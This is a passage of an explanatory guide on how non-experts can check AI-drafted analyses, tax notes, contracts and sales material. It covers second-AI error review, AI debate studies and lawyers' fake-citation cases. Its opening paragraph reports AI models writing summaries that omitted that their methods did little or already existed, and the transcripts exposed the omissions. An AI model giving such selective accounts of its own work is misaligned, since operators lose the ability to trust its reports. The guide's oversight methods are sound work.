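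According to Owen and Bye, the write-ups weren't directly untrue, but they described the new methods in detail while omitting that the methods did little, already existed, or both. The models' transcripts revealed these omissions. An operator who receives an AI's analysis should therefore ask for the full record of what it tried, including failed attempts, and compare that with the summary. Someone who knows no statistics can still see from the record if the AI ran 30 versions of an analysis and reported only one.

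### Tracing claims to a source

Suppose the AI has written a two-page note telling the founder which foreign customers to charge value added tax (VAT). Nobody at the company knows tax, but much of the note consists of statements that anyone can look up. The founder can go through them in order:

1. Copy out every figure, date, name, quotation and rule, and every fact about the company or its customers.
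2. For each one, open a source that no AI wrote. For a tax rule that means the tax authority's own page, and for a customer's details the signed order. A link from the AI is fine if the founder opens it, but the AI's summary of the page is not.
3. Paste the sentence that supports the statement beside it, and compare the country, the date and any exceptions.
4. Mark the statement as supported, contradicted or not found. Anything unsupported comes out of the note or goes to someone who knows tax.

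This catches invented citations, old tax rates and wrong customer details. It works best when a single document contains the right answer, as the company filings did in Lijo's experiment. It doesn't catch omissions or bad reasoning from true statements. For example, the note might quote the rule for business customers correctly but apply it to a private individual.

Looking things up is much less effective when the answer requires interpretation. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, in the same four fields. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer, knew that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes per question researching online without AI. The researchers had written or altered the questions so that nobody could find the answers by pasting the questions into a search engine.

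The freelancers with no further help were right 74% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. After their research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. A $15 bonus for each correct answer, offered to the last 39 people, did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people treated support for any of the AI's claims as support for its conclusion. The founder could easily do the same by confirming nine tax rates and then trusting the tenth line of the note, the only one about whom to charge.

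Two changes to the procedure may help. Before searching, the founder can write down what they would expect to find if the note were wrong. For the few statements that matter most, a colleague who hasn't read the note can research the question from scratch. The main advantage is that the AI's answer can't sway them. In the same study, ten people who never saw the AI's answers were right 73% of the time, so they lost almost nothing by working without them. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106. But another two scored 50% and 58%, and a group of ten is too small to show that unaided research is better.

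### Looking for what is missing

Tracing only covers what is in the draft, so it can't reveal omissions. A general instruction to look for gaps isn't enough either, since Virk and Liu's reviewers had one and still overlooked most omissions. With a checklist, a reviewer can look for missing items without already knowing what a complete document contains.

The list should come from a regulator, a professional association or a standards body. European data-protection law, for example, sets out what the designer's privacy notice has to tell people, including who holds their data, why, for how long, and how to complain. The designer should find the list before reading the draft, then write next to each item the sentence that deals with it. If an item seems irrelevant, the designer should write down why. An expert can then deal with the items left blank in much less time than the whole document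 would take.

The evidence on having the AI write the checklist is discouraging. Half of the 106 freelancers also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. Experts judged only about 40% of these questions likely to send a non-expert in a useful direction, and the freelancers who received them did no better than those who did not (73% against 74%). Newer models would write better questions, but they would still be most likely to leave out whatever they had left out of the draft.

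A checklist is poor at detecting items that are present but bad. A section headed "How long we keep your data" that says only "for as long as necessary" meets the checklist's requirement, but the customer may learn nothing from it. The designer can also pick the wrong list, such as one for another country. No standard list includes details specific to one company, such as the voice recordings its product stores.

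### Having a second AI look for specific errors

A second AI can read the whole document in a minute and can draw on more knowledge of law and tax than anyone at the company has. There is now good evidence for splitting the check into two steps, finding possible errors and judging whether each one is real, instead of using the simplest method, which is to ask the AI whether the document is correct. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built a system called OSVerify for checking mathematical proofs when human experts have little time. It relies on the idea that judging whether one alleged error is real is much easier than finding an error in a long argument.

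OSVerify first looks for possible errors in the whole proof, then in each half, then in each quarter. This produces many complaints, some of them false. A separate step then checks the complaints one at a time against the full proof and classifies each error as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. OSVerify repeats this check 16 times per complaint and rejects the proof if it classifies any one error as serious in enough of those checks.

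The researchers compared OSVerify with asking the same model 16 times whether the whole proof was right and counting the votes. They set both methods to reject no more than 5% of the correct proofs. With the open model gpt-oss-120b, voting caught 38% of the wrong proofs in a set of university competition problems, and OSVerify caught 70%. For research-level problems, the figures were 36% and 58%. On average across the tests, OSVerify left 46% fewer wrong proofs for human experts to read. Extra votes helped only at first, because they just give a more precise estimate of the same model's verdict.

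Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI. OSVerify found real mistakes in all 11, though the main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected. In another paper, it found a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of ordinary AI review had missed.

A company can copy the method by hand:

1. Open a new conversation with a model from a different company. Supply the document and the facts it depends on, without saying who wrote it or what anyone thinks of it.
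2. Ask for specific errors, each with the exact words at fault and the harm they could do. Ask about the whole document first and then about each section.
3. For each error on the list, open another new conversation. Give it the document and that one complaint, and ask whether the error is real and whether it matters.
4. Trace the surviving complaints to a source, or send them to an expert. Don't let the reviewing AI rewrite the document.

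This should catch contradictions between clauses, wrong calculations and misused terms. It is unclear how well it works outside mathematics, because a proof contains nearly everything needed to judge it, while a contract can have no internal errors and still promise the wrong service. Even in mathematics, the check missed 42% of the wrong research-level proofs.

The last step is needed because reviewers also spoil good work, and some AI reviewers spoil a lot of it. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) compared two models that were equally good at answering 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Each then reviewed a third model's answers, 786 of which were right, and could replace any it disagreed with.

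| Reviewer | Right when answering alone | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Right after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku 4.5 | 803 | 98 | 122 | 762 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 803 | 93 | 66 | 813 |

Haiku 4.5 fixed slightly more errors than GPT-5.4-mini but made the answers worse overall. A team choosing its reviewer by benchmark scores would have seen no difference between the two. The team would do better to test each candidate on work whose answers it already knows and count both the errors the candidate fixes and the errors it introduces. The software company can do this with code, but the best reviewer of its code may not be the best reviewer of its tax notes.

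#### When two AIs agree

When the second AI finds nothing wrong, the founder has less reason to feel reassured if the two systems tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose each of two AIs gets 15% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong on 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of questions and both are right on 72.25%. When they agree, the chance that they are wrong is 2.25 ÷ 74.5, or 3%. Now suppose the second AI also gets wrong two thirds of the questions that the first gets wrong. Both are then wrong on 10% of questions and right on 80%, so when they agree, the chance that they are wrong is 10 ÷ 90, or 11%, only 4 percentage points lower than with one AI alone.

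Bui and Mai's study of 48 reports on electricity demand in Singapore gives an extreme case. The researchers compared the average forecasting error stated in each report with the latest result in the notebook behind it. The two figures matched in 43 reports, but both were wrong in 35 of those. A single small model had produced both figures, so this is closer to one AI repeating itself than to two AIs agreeing. Different models should share fewer mistakes, but they learn from much of the same text, and any false information in the request certainly reaches all of them.

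Disagreement is more useful. In the example, where the two AIs' mistakes overlap, they disagree on 10% of questions, and those disagreements expose a third of the first AI's errors. That is a better detection rate than the founder's, as long as someone can tell which answer is right.

### Having two AIs argue opposite sides

When two AI systems argue for opposite answers, a reviewer who does not know the field can have each attack the other's case and then decide between them. AI safety researchers call this method *debate*. They hope that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when an able opponent is looking for its weak points.

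In the 2024 paper *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked people questions about stories that only the AI debaters could read. The human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. But the debaters had the advantage of being able to quote the stories. Kenton and colleagues found the same year that when debaters had no such advantage, AI judges did not consistently do better with a debate than by answering directly.

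Two later experiments used human judges and compared debate with a single AI adviser arguing for one answer. One is the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues. The other, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used little-known scientific and technical subjects and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, each taking three turns of at most 100 words.

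| Experiment | Before debate | After debate | Before a single adviser | After a single adviser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped judges in both studies, while a single adviser did not help in either. In the COVID-19 study, judges with mainstream views on the pandemic switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9% of debates, compared with 23% of sessions with one adviser. But each question had only two possible answers, so the 57.6% accuracy in the newer study is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Groups of judges using a weighted vote did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

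The single adviser was a weak comparison, because the researchers made it argue for the wrong answer half the time. Real AI systems are right more often than that. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, where the AI was right 75% of the time, half the participants read its arguments for both answers before questioning it. They did better than the others on the questions the AI had got wrong. Over all questions, they scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be chance, and neither group did better than the AI alone.

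Debate therefore seems worth the trouble when the founder already has a reason to doubt a particular answer, for example because two AIs disagree about it. As a routine check on answers that are mostly right, it could do as much harm as good. It also needs a question with two opposing answers, so it won't reveal a missing clause that nobody thought to ask about. To run one:

1. Turn the doubt into a yes-or-no question, and write down an answer and a level of confidence.
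2. Ask one AI to argue for yes and another for no, in 100 words each, quoting the exact text they rely on.
3. Show each the other's argument and ask for a reply, twice.
4. Look up every quotation, then answer the question again. If colleagues are judging too, have them write down their answers before they discuss it.

Handing the final decision to a cheaper AI is risky. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, reading the debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%. The drop could be due to chance, but most of the AI judges improved much less than the human judges, if at all.

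### Choosing an outside expert

The founder can judge a restaurant after eating there, but may never find out whether a tax adviser was any good. Economists call services like tax advice *credence goods*, meaning that buyers can't judge their quality even after buying them. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Their example was an operation to remove an appendix, after which the patient feels the same whether or not the appendix was diseased.

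The seller of a credence good often decides what the buyer needs and then supplies it, so the seller has an incentive to do too much work or to charge for work not done. A seller on a fixed fee may do too little instead. The founder can reduce the first problem by paying one person only to list the faults in the note, and deciding afterwards who should fix them. AI output in an unfamiliar field is also a credence good, so the founder gains from hiring an expert only if experts are easier to judge than the note.

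They usually are. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably choose between experts who disagree. He identifies five kinds of evidence, which a founder looking for a tax adviser could use as follows:

| Evidence | What the founder can do | Its weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The experts' arguments | Put one adviser's objection to the other and see whether the reply deals with it | A good speaker can sound right |
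| Agreement from other experts | Ask a third adviser who hasn't heard the first two | They may all rely on the same source |
| Appraisals by people who know the field, including qualifications | Look the adviser up in the professional register | A licence covers more subjects than anyone practises |
| Interests and biases | Ask what the adviser earns from each course of action | An adviser with an interest may still be right |
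| Track record | Ask how the adviser's past clients fared when the tax authority inspected them | Advisers choose which clients to mention |

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. Some expert claims are impossible for a novice to judge when the expert makes them but easy to judge later. For example, someone who knows no astronomy cannot assess a prediction of an eclipse, but can see on the day whether it happens. Similarly, a tax inspection can later show whether advice on VAT was correct.

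He also explains when agreement between experts adds no evidence. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's own opinion. Agreement counts only if the others would have noticed if the first expert had been wrong. The same applies to a second AI that has read the first one's answer.

### Working with the expert

Auditors have to rely on fields they don't know as a matter of routine. An accountant auditing an oil company needs a geologist's estimate of how much oil is in the ground. An international standard, ISA 620, *Using the Work of an Auditor's Expert*, sets out what the auditor must do:

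1. Establish that the expert is competent in the relevant speciality and has no interest that would distort the result.
2. Learn enough about the field to define the job and to judge whether the result serves the audit.
3. Agree on the scope of the work, who does what, and the form of the report, in writing where appropriate.
4. Evaluate the result. The auditor considers whether the conclusions are reasonable and fit the other evidence, whether the main assumptions and methods make sense, and whether any important source data were complete and accurate.
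5. If the work isn't adequate, agree on more work with the expert or find another way to check.

The auditor remains solely responsible for the audit opinion. ISA 620 describes what the profession considers good practice, but it doesn't show how many errors auditors catch this way. It is still a sensible model for the founder because the auditor doesn't have to redo the geology. The auditor can check that the production figures the geologist used match the company's records, just as the founder can check that the tax adviser used the right list of customers.

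The second step is a weaker version of Lightcone's rule. The founder needs to understand the adviser's work well enough to ask for the right thing, but doesn't have to be able to do it. An hour of tracing claims and working through a checklist gives the founder much of that understanding and shows where the adviser should spend time.

#### Writing a narrow brief

"Please look over this note" leaves the adviser to guess what matters, and the company pays for the guessing. A brief for the VAT note could fit on half a page:

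- **The decision.** The company will send invoices to 40 foreign customers on Monday, using this note.
- **The question.** Is the tax treatment right for each of the four types of customer in the note?
- **The facts.** A list of the customers gives their countries, whether they are businesses, and what they bought.
- **Work already done.** An AI wrote the note. The founder has traced the tax rates to the authorities' websites but found no source for two statements, marked in yellow.
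- **The answer wanted.** For each error, the adviser gives the words at fault, what could happen, and the correction, and says which parts of the note they did not check.
- **One open question.** What should the note cover that it doesn't?

The open question is there because an adviser who answers exactly what the founder asked may never mention that the company should have registered for the tax in the first place. On the most important point, the founder can also ask for the adviser's own answer before sending the note, since experts can be swayed too, as the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions were. The same form works for a lawyer, with questions that suit the contract.

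#### Using one check many times

An expert's fee is easier to justify if the company uses the checked material repeatedly. *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) studies a first-year economics course at a British university. The lecturer used Google's NotebookLM to turn the course's slides, readings and assessment guidance into podcasts, answers to common questions, and study guides with quizzes. A named teaching assistant then checked everything once, before a class of 85 students used it.

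The assistant only had to compare the material with the course documents, checking whether the definitions matched the slides, the terms were the ones the course used, the examples suited the level, and the documents supported the quiz answers. That is far less work than checking the material against all of economics. The first drafts were usable but not good enough to release, and the assistant had vague or mismatched sections regenerated.

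Students scored 2.34 marks more out of 50 on that half of the exam than Dang and Nguyen would have expected from the other half and the previous year's results. The share of students scoring below the mark many employers require fell by 24.7 percentage points. No group received unchecked AI material, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from the check and how much from having extra revision material.

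The company can work out how many times it must use a template before a lawyer's review pays for itself. According to its review table, errors cost an average of $25 per standard confidentiality agreement. A lawyer who catches 70% of the errors saves $17.50 on each agreement made from the template, so a $600 review pays for itself after 35 agreements. If the lawyer charges $200 for such a short document, the review pays for itself after 12.

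The lawyer's approval covers only the text that the lawyer saw. The company should record who checked the template, when, for which country and for what kind of deal, and set a date for checking it again. The AI may fill in the names and dates but shouldn't change anything else. Before sending an agreement, the founder can use the word processor's compare function to see every difference from the approved version, which takes a minute and requires no legal knowledge. If someone later finds an error that the lawyer missed, it will be in every copy, and the company will need a list of the customers who signed one.

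## Reviewing AI-drafted legal material

The lawyer-approved confidentiality agreement is the easy part of the software company's legal work. The founder also asks AI to explain a supplier's terms and draft customer contracts, and may want its help with an angry letter from a customer's lawyer. How much checking each job needs depends on how the company will use the output. A wrong explanation does no harm until somebody acts on it, but a contract binds the company as soon as the founder signs it.

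| Legal work | Example | Who checks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding a document | The founder asks what a supplier's cancellation terms mean | The founder, against the words of the document |
| Reusing a template that a lawyer approved | A confidentiality agreement for a new contractor | The founder, who fills in the facts and compares the text with the approved version |
| Anything else that the company signs, files, or sends in a dispute | A new customer contract, or a reply to a legal threat | A lawyer who knows the field, before it goes out. The founder checks the facts |

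Work can move down this table. If the AI explains that the company can leave a supplier's contract with 30 days' notice, the founder can ask for the exact words and find them in the document. But if the company is about to send the notice, the lawyer should check first, because a missed exception could be expensive. A template also moves down as soon as a customer sends it back with a sentence changed, though the lawyer then needs to read only that sentence.

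Disputes belong in the last row even when little money seems to be at stake, because a company can admit fault in a friendly reply or miss a deadline it didn't notice. It can skip the lawyer for an ordinary contract if the fee would be more than the review is likely to save. In that case, a template is still safer than a new AI draft that nobody at the company can judge.

### Which legal errors a founder can see

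Inventing court cases is the best-known mistake AI makes in legal work, and the easiest to catch. In 2023, a judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for a brief that cited many cases ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes US court records. Anyone can paste in a citation and see whether the case exists. The tool checks one citation at a time, which is enough for a letter.

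A real case that doesn't support the claim is harder to spot. The founder can search the judgment for a quoted sentence, but must read it carefully to tell whether the AI has described the decision correctly. Even a lawyer can fail to fix such errors properly. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer whose opponents complained of invented quotations in an AI-revised brief. The lawyer's correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

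The founder can only partly check whether a draft relies on law from the wrong place or date. They can see which state's law a contract names and look up the current version of a statute on a government website. But they probably can't tell whether the law where the customer is based applies anyway, or whether a court has since changed what the statute means. Lawyers use paid services called citators to check whether later courts have overturned a decision, and Free Law Project is building a free one.

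Contracts rarely cite cases, so the errors that matter most to the founder are missing clauses and conflicting terms, which are hard for a layperson to spot. In *AI can give you an answer*, the Australian lawyer Zoe Butler (2026) warns that AI can't reliably tell whether a contract shifts risk through its definitions, or whether a clause that works on its own causes problems when read with the rest. Her clients often arrive with a clear AI answer that leaves out a fact they never thought to mention. Butler earns her living from such clients, but her account agrees with Virk and Liu's finding that reviewers overlook omissions.

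### How accurate AI is at legal work

In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, Narayanan and Singh (2026) tested four small, cheap AI models on 22 types of contract clause. Each request targeted one of 34 ways a clause can fail, and the models produced 8,956 clauses. Three AI graders scored every clause on nine qualities, from legal soundness to grammar. Each clause's final grade was its worst score, so good grammar couldn't make up for an unenforceable term.

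| Final grade | Share of clauses |
| --- | --- |
| Ready to use | 23.9% |
| Generally safe | 16.8% |
| Ambiguous or risky | 36.3% |
| Problematic or possibly unenforceable | 22.9% |
| Highly dangerous | Under 0.1% |

The hardest clauses in contracts between businesses included indemnities, limits on liability, and termination. In one typical failure, the draft capped the supplier's liability at the fees paid but left out exceptions for fraud, breaches of confidentiality, and intellectual-property infringement. Narayanan and Singh treat the omission as a defect because it makes the cap harder to enforce, but a founder who sells software might welcome it because it appears to protect the company more.

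These figures are a poor estimate of the company's error rate. The requests were designed to expose problems, and larger models would surely do better. Even among the four models tested, the share of clauses in the two worst grades ranged from 12.8% to 27.9%. People checked only about a tenth of the grades, and one of the three graders was also one of the models under test. But the ranking of clauses is useful, because the clauses the founder is least able to judge are among those the models drafted worst.

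*XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) tests drafting a contract separately from reviewing one. It uses official Japanese model contracts, on which a committee supervised by lawyers wrote a commentary. In the drafting test, an AI model turns a list of agreed terms into a contract and earns credit for each term it carries out consistently. In the review test, it reads a clause and earns credit for each point it raises from the committee's commentary. The best open model scored 83% on drafting and 24% on review. Anthropic's Claude Opus scored 48% on review.

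The two percentages measure different things, and a reviewer could make a good point that the committee left out. Still, the low review scores are a reason not to treat an AI's list of problems with a contract as complete. An AI can draft a contract with everything the founder asked for and still miss half the issues the lawyers would have raised.

Hicks cites a test by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Checking only that the cited cases exist would not catch these errors.

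Lawyers don't always give better advice than AI. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), a human expert and several AI models advised a client in a consumer dispute, and the expert scored lower than every model. One expert can't represent the whole profession, but a founder who wants a general explanation of their options may well get a better one from AI than from a busy lawyer's short email.

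#### Whether laypeople can tell good legal advice from bad

Laypeople often prefer legal advice from an AI, but this doesn't show that they can judge it. In two experiments in *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), participants who didn't know the source were more willing to act on legal advice from an AI than from lawyers. The AI's advice was harder to read, with an average complexity score of 72 against 57 for the lawyers. The researchers suggest people may have mistaken complexity for quality. They also note that lawyers tend to hedge and give both sides, which may make sound advice less attractive.

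These results concern willingness to act, and the participants may have been right to prefer the AI. Evidence on whether laypeople can spot wrong answers is less encouraging. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, which included questions on contract and evidence law, freelancers did no better than the AI they were checking. If the AI and the lawyer disagree about a clause, the founder should send the AI's argument to the lawyer and ask what is wrong with it, rather than pick the more convincing answer.

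### Lawyers who did not check

A lawyer is a better reviewer than the founder only if the lawyer reads the work. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, maintains a database of court decisions about AI-invented material, mostly fake citations. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

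Vaquill, a company that sells US legal data, analysed the database in October, when it held 1,492 American cases. People without a lawyer accounted for 59% of them and lawyers for 39%, close to the 60% to 40% split in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), from June. The best source on law firm size is older. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and offices responsible, 50.4% were lawyers working alone and 39.5% had two to 25 lawyers. Small practices dominate the American legal profession, so this doesn't prove that their lawyers are more careless than others.

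The database can't provide an error rate either. It covers decisions in which a court dealt with the problem, so it leaves out every fake citation that nobody noticed. It also has almost nothing on contracts, which judges don't read until there is a dispute. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI, and he told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered".

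The 587 cases that involve lawyers are the interesting ones for the founder. Any lawyer can recognise a fake citation by looking it up, so most of these failures probably happened because the lawyers didn't check. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a Utah firm filed a petition that neither of the lawyers responsible had reviewed, and it cited a case that ChatGPT had invented for a law clerk.

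Knowing that AI makes mistakes doesn't guarantee that people will check for them. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised a court not to cite fake cases again, then cited more in the next sentence. The article also describes a Boston University experiment in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT summarises academic sources badly and struggles with complex maths. The students checked the summaries more often, but the warning made no significant difference to how often they checked the maths. Some students blamed the time limit.

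Two older cases in Charlotin's database are closer to the founder's position, because the AI material passed between a client and the person the client had hired:

- **Nobody knew whose job it was to check.** Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, had lost his licence when he used Google's chatbot Bard to look for helpful cases. He passed three to his own lawyer, who put them in a court filing, and all three were fake. The two sides had misunderstood who would verify them.
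- **The expert was a bargain.** A man in an American appeal paid an online consultant, supposedly a lawyer, to prepare his documents cheaply. At least 22 of the 24 cases cited were fake. The court dismissed the appeal and ordered him to pay $10,000.

The founder can guard against the first problem by telling the lawyer which parts AI wrote and agreeing in writing who checks what. Checking the official register of lawyers would deal with much of the second. If the lawyer's letter cites cases, the founder can also look them up, which takes a few minutes and is one of the few legal checks a layperson can do as well as an expert.

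#### What the profession requires of lawyers

In Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, the American Bar Association explained how its model rules of conduct apply to generative AI (GAI). The amount of checking required "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task", according to a passage quoted by Vaquill. A lawyer who asks AI for a list of the defined terms in a contract might need only a quick look at the result, but one who asks for a brief has to open every case it cites. The lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for it, whatever tool they used.

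The opinion builds on an older duty of competence. Lawyers who take on work in a field they don't know can study it until they are competent or work with a lawyer who already is. Rereading the draft more carefully isn't one of the options. The founder can hardly study enough law for one contract, so the remaining option is to work with a lawyer.

Several states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, have published their own guidance, according to 2Civility's *Breaking Down the ABA's Guidance on Using Generative AI in Legal Practice*. Legal AI Governance's *ABA Formal Opinion 512*, an unsigned guide, finds that state opinions since July 2024 mostly follow the ABA's national opinion and add local details. Courts have also become stricter about excuses. In April 2026, a federal appeals court warned a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a product made for lawyers, that the risk remains even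 with tools from trusted legal suppliers. In June, another federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each. It said it might have been more lenient if they had admitted using AI when they first corrected the filing.

A client can therefore reasonably ask whether a lawyer will use AI on the work and who will read its output. If the lawyer's software does all the checking, the founder may be paying $600 for a second AI review.

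### Keeping legal questions confidential

In the United States, attorney-client privilege lets a client withhold confidential conversations with a lawyer from opponents and the courts. A client who discusses the same problem with an AI system may not have that protection.

Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, was the first American judge to rule on the question. Bradley Heppner, an executive facing an investigation for fraud, used Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself, and later shared them with his lawyers. Federal agents seized about 31 of these documents when they searched his home. Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read them, for three reasons:

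1. Claude isn't a lawyer, so the chats weren't conversations between a client and a lawyer.
2. The chats weren't confidential. Heppner had accepted a privacy policy that let Anthropic collect them, train its models on them, and disclose them to others, including government authorities.
3. Heppner's lawyers hadn't told him to use Claude, so he wasn't using it to obtain legal advice from them. Claude itself disclaims giving any.

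Heppner's documents didn't become privileged when he later sent them to his lawyers. Anything his lawyers had told him also lost its protection once he typed it into Claude. His claim under the *work product* doctrine, which covers material that a lawyer, or someone acting for a lawyer, prepares for a court case, failed too.

Heppner drafted his defence with AI first, roughly as Lightcone's memo recommends. Doing so may still be a good way to learn, but the other side might get to read the drafts.

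The ruling is narrower than some reports suggested. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) argues that using AI for a legal matter does not always waive privilege, since Rakoff applied the ordinary rules. He left open whether Claude could count as a lawyer's agent if the lawyer had told the client to use it. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) adds that a private AI tool, or a provider with a different privacy policy, might also change the result. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) warns that the reasoning also applies to some business-grade services, so a paid subscription may not protect privilege.

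Other judges don't have to follow Rakoff's decision. Rakoff declined to follow an earlier decision from his own district. In Warner v. Gilbarco, a civil case in Michigan, a federal court had already taken a different view of a self-represented person's use of ChatGPT. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* describes that ruling as protecting AI-assisted work product. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call Rakoff's decision flawed and fear that it will cut people off from legal help from AI. They have a point, since people who can't afford a lawyer have the most reason to ask an AI, but a founder can't count on winning that argument in court.

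In another ruling, on 2 December 2026, a magistrate judge in Kansas decided that Alan Tillman, who was defending himself against Airbnb in a trademark case, had breached a court order on confidential documents. He had let an AI agent, OpenAI's Codex, open a folder of Airbnb's files without first certifying the safeguards that the order required. Tillman argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files never left his own drive, but the judge held that giving the agent access was enough (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). The ruling interprets one court order, and a confidentiality agreement with a customer may be worded differently. The founder should still read that agreement before giving an agent access to the company's shared drive or pasting a customer's contract into a second AI for review.

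In everyday drafting, it is sensible to write to an AI as if the customer might one day read the chat, leaving out names and trade secrets the task doesn't need and avoiding questions like "Our product will probably break their rules, how do we hide it?" The lawyer's emails should stay out of the chat. Once a dispute looks likely, the founder should call the lawyer before asking an AI about it. If the lawyer tells the founder to use AI, that instruction should be in writing.

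### A customer contract, from first draft to signature

Suppose a new customer will pay the company $2,000 a month, or $24,000 a year, starting on 1 January 2027. The founder gives an AI system the agreed terms and receives a nine-page contract. The deal, the fees and the lawyer's answers here are all invented. Three of the clauses matter most:

- **A limit on liability.** The company will pay no more in "damages for breach" than the fees it has received over the previous 12 months.
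- **An indemnity.** This is a promise to cover someone else's losses. The company will cover "all losses" if an outsider makes a claim against the customer that relates to the software.
- **A renewal clause.** The contract renews every year unless one side gives 90 days' notice.

The founder first compares the draft with the order and the emails, and finds two errors. The draft promises weekend support, which the company doesn't offer, and its notice period isn't the 30 days the founder had agreed to. The founder corrects both without any legal knowledge.

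The next step is to turn the clauses into dates and amounts. With 90 days' notice, the customer would have had to cancel the first year by 2 October, but with 30 days it has until 1 December. Working out the amounts also shows that the most the company would owe under the liability limit is $2,000 if the software fails in February, after one payment, but $24,000 by the end of the year. The founder can see that this is odd, but can't tell whether a court would accept it or whether the customer's lawyer will object.

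The founder then removes the customer's name and asks a second AI for specific errors. Among its complaints is that the indemnity may have no upper limit, because a payment under an indemnity might not count as "damages for breach". The founder can't judge this either, so it becomes the first of five questions to the lawyer:

1. Does the limit on liability cover what we would owe under the indemnity? If not, what is the most we could owe?
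2. Is the limit enforceable under the law this contract names, and which exceptions should it have?
3. Would we have to pay for a claim that the customer caused, and who would control the defence?
4. Is the automatic renewal valid for this customer, and do we have to send a reminder or announce price changes?
5. What is missing that a contract for this kind of software should contain?

The founder sends the lawyer the questions, the draft, a one-paragraph description of the deal, and a note that AI wrote the contract and the founder has checked only the facts. Three days later, the lawyer replies that the limit probably doesn't cover the indemnity. The new version restricts the indemnity to claims that the software infringes someone else's rights, and sets a separate limit for it. It also adds a clause nobody had thought of, on returning the customer's data when the contract ends.

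The founder compares the two versions before signing. The lawyer's standard renewal wording has changed the notice period to 60 days, so the founder changes it back to 30 and tells the lawyer.

| Step | Who | Time | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compare the draft with the order and emails | Founder | 15 minutes | $25 |
| Turn the clauses into amounts and dates | Founder | 15 minutes | $25 |
| Run the second AI and write the questions | Founder | 15 minutes | $25 |
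| Answer the questions and correct the draft | Lawyer | 2 hours | $600 |
| Compare the corrected version with the deal | Founder | 15 minutes | $25 |
| Total | | 3 hours | $700 |

That is about 3% of the first year's fees. If the founder had stopped after the first two steps, the company would have signed a contract with the right notice period but possibly unlimited liability. If the founder had sent the draft straight to the lawyer, the contract would have gone out with a promise of weekend support.

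Spending $700 on every contract would be hard to justify when customers pay $2,000 a year. The founder can therefore ask the lawyer, during the same review, which parts of the contract they may change without asking again. The founder can then use it as a template for the next customer, and the lawyer needs to see the new contract only if that customer wants different terms.

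## Reviewing AI-drafted sales material

The promise of weekend support that the founder removed from the contract could just as easily appear in a sales email, which no lawyer would read. Sales material is still easier for the company to check than a contract, because much of it is about the company's own software, which the engineers know better than any outside expert. They know much less about persuasion and pricing, and nobody at the company knows the rules on advertising.

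Suppose the founder is busy with a large deal, so an engineer asks an AI system for an email to 300 possible customers. The draft reads well, but each part of it needs a different check:

| Part of the draft | What would support it | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Our customers spend 40% less time on invoices." | Measurements from more than one or two customers | An engineer |
| "Unlike our main competitor, we answer calls at weekends." | Both companies' support hours today | An engineer |
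| "Order by Friday and your price will never rise." | A decision to make this offer | The founder |
| "It changed how we work," says a hospital manager. | A real customer who used those words and agreed to the quotation | The founder |
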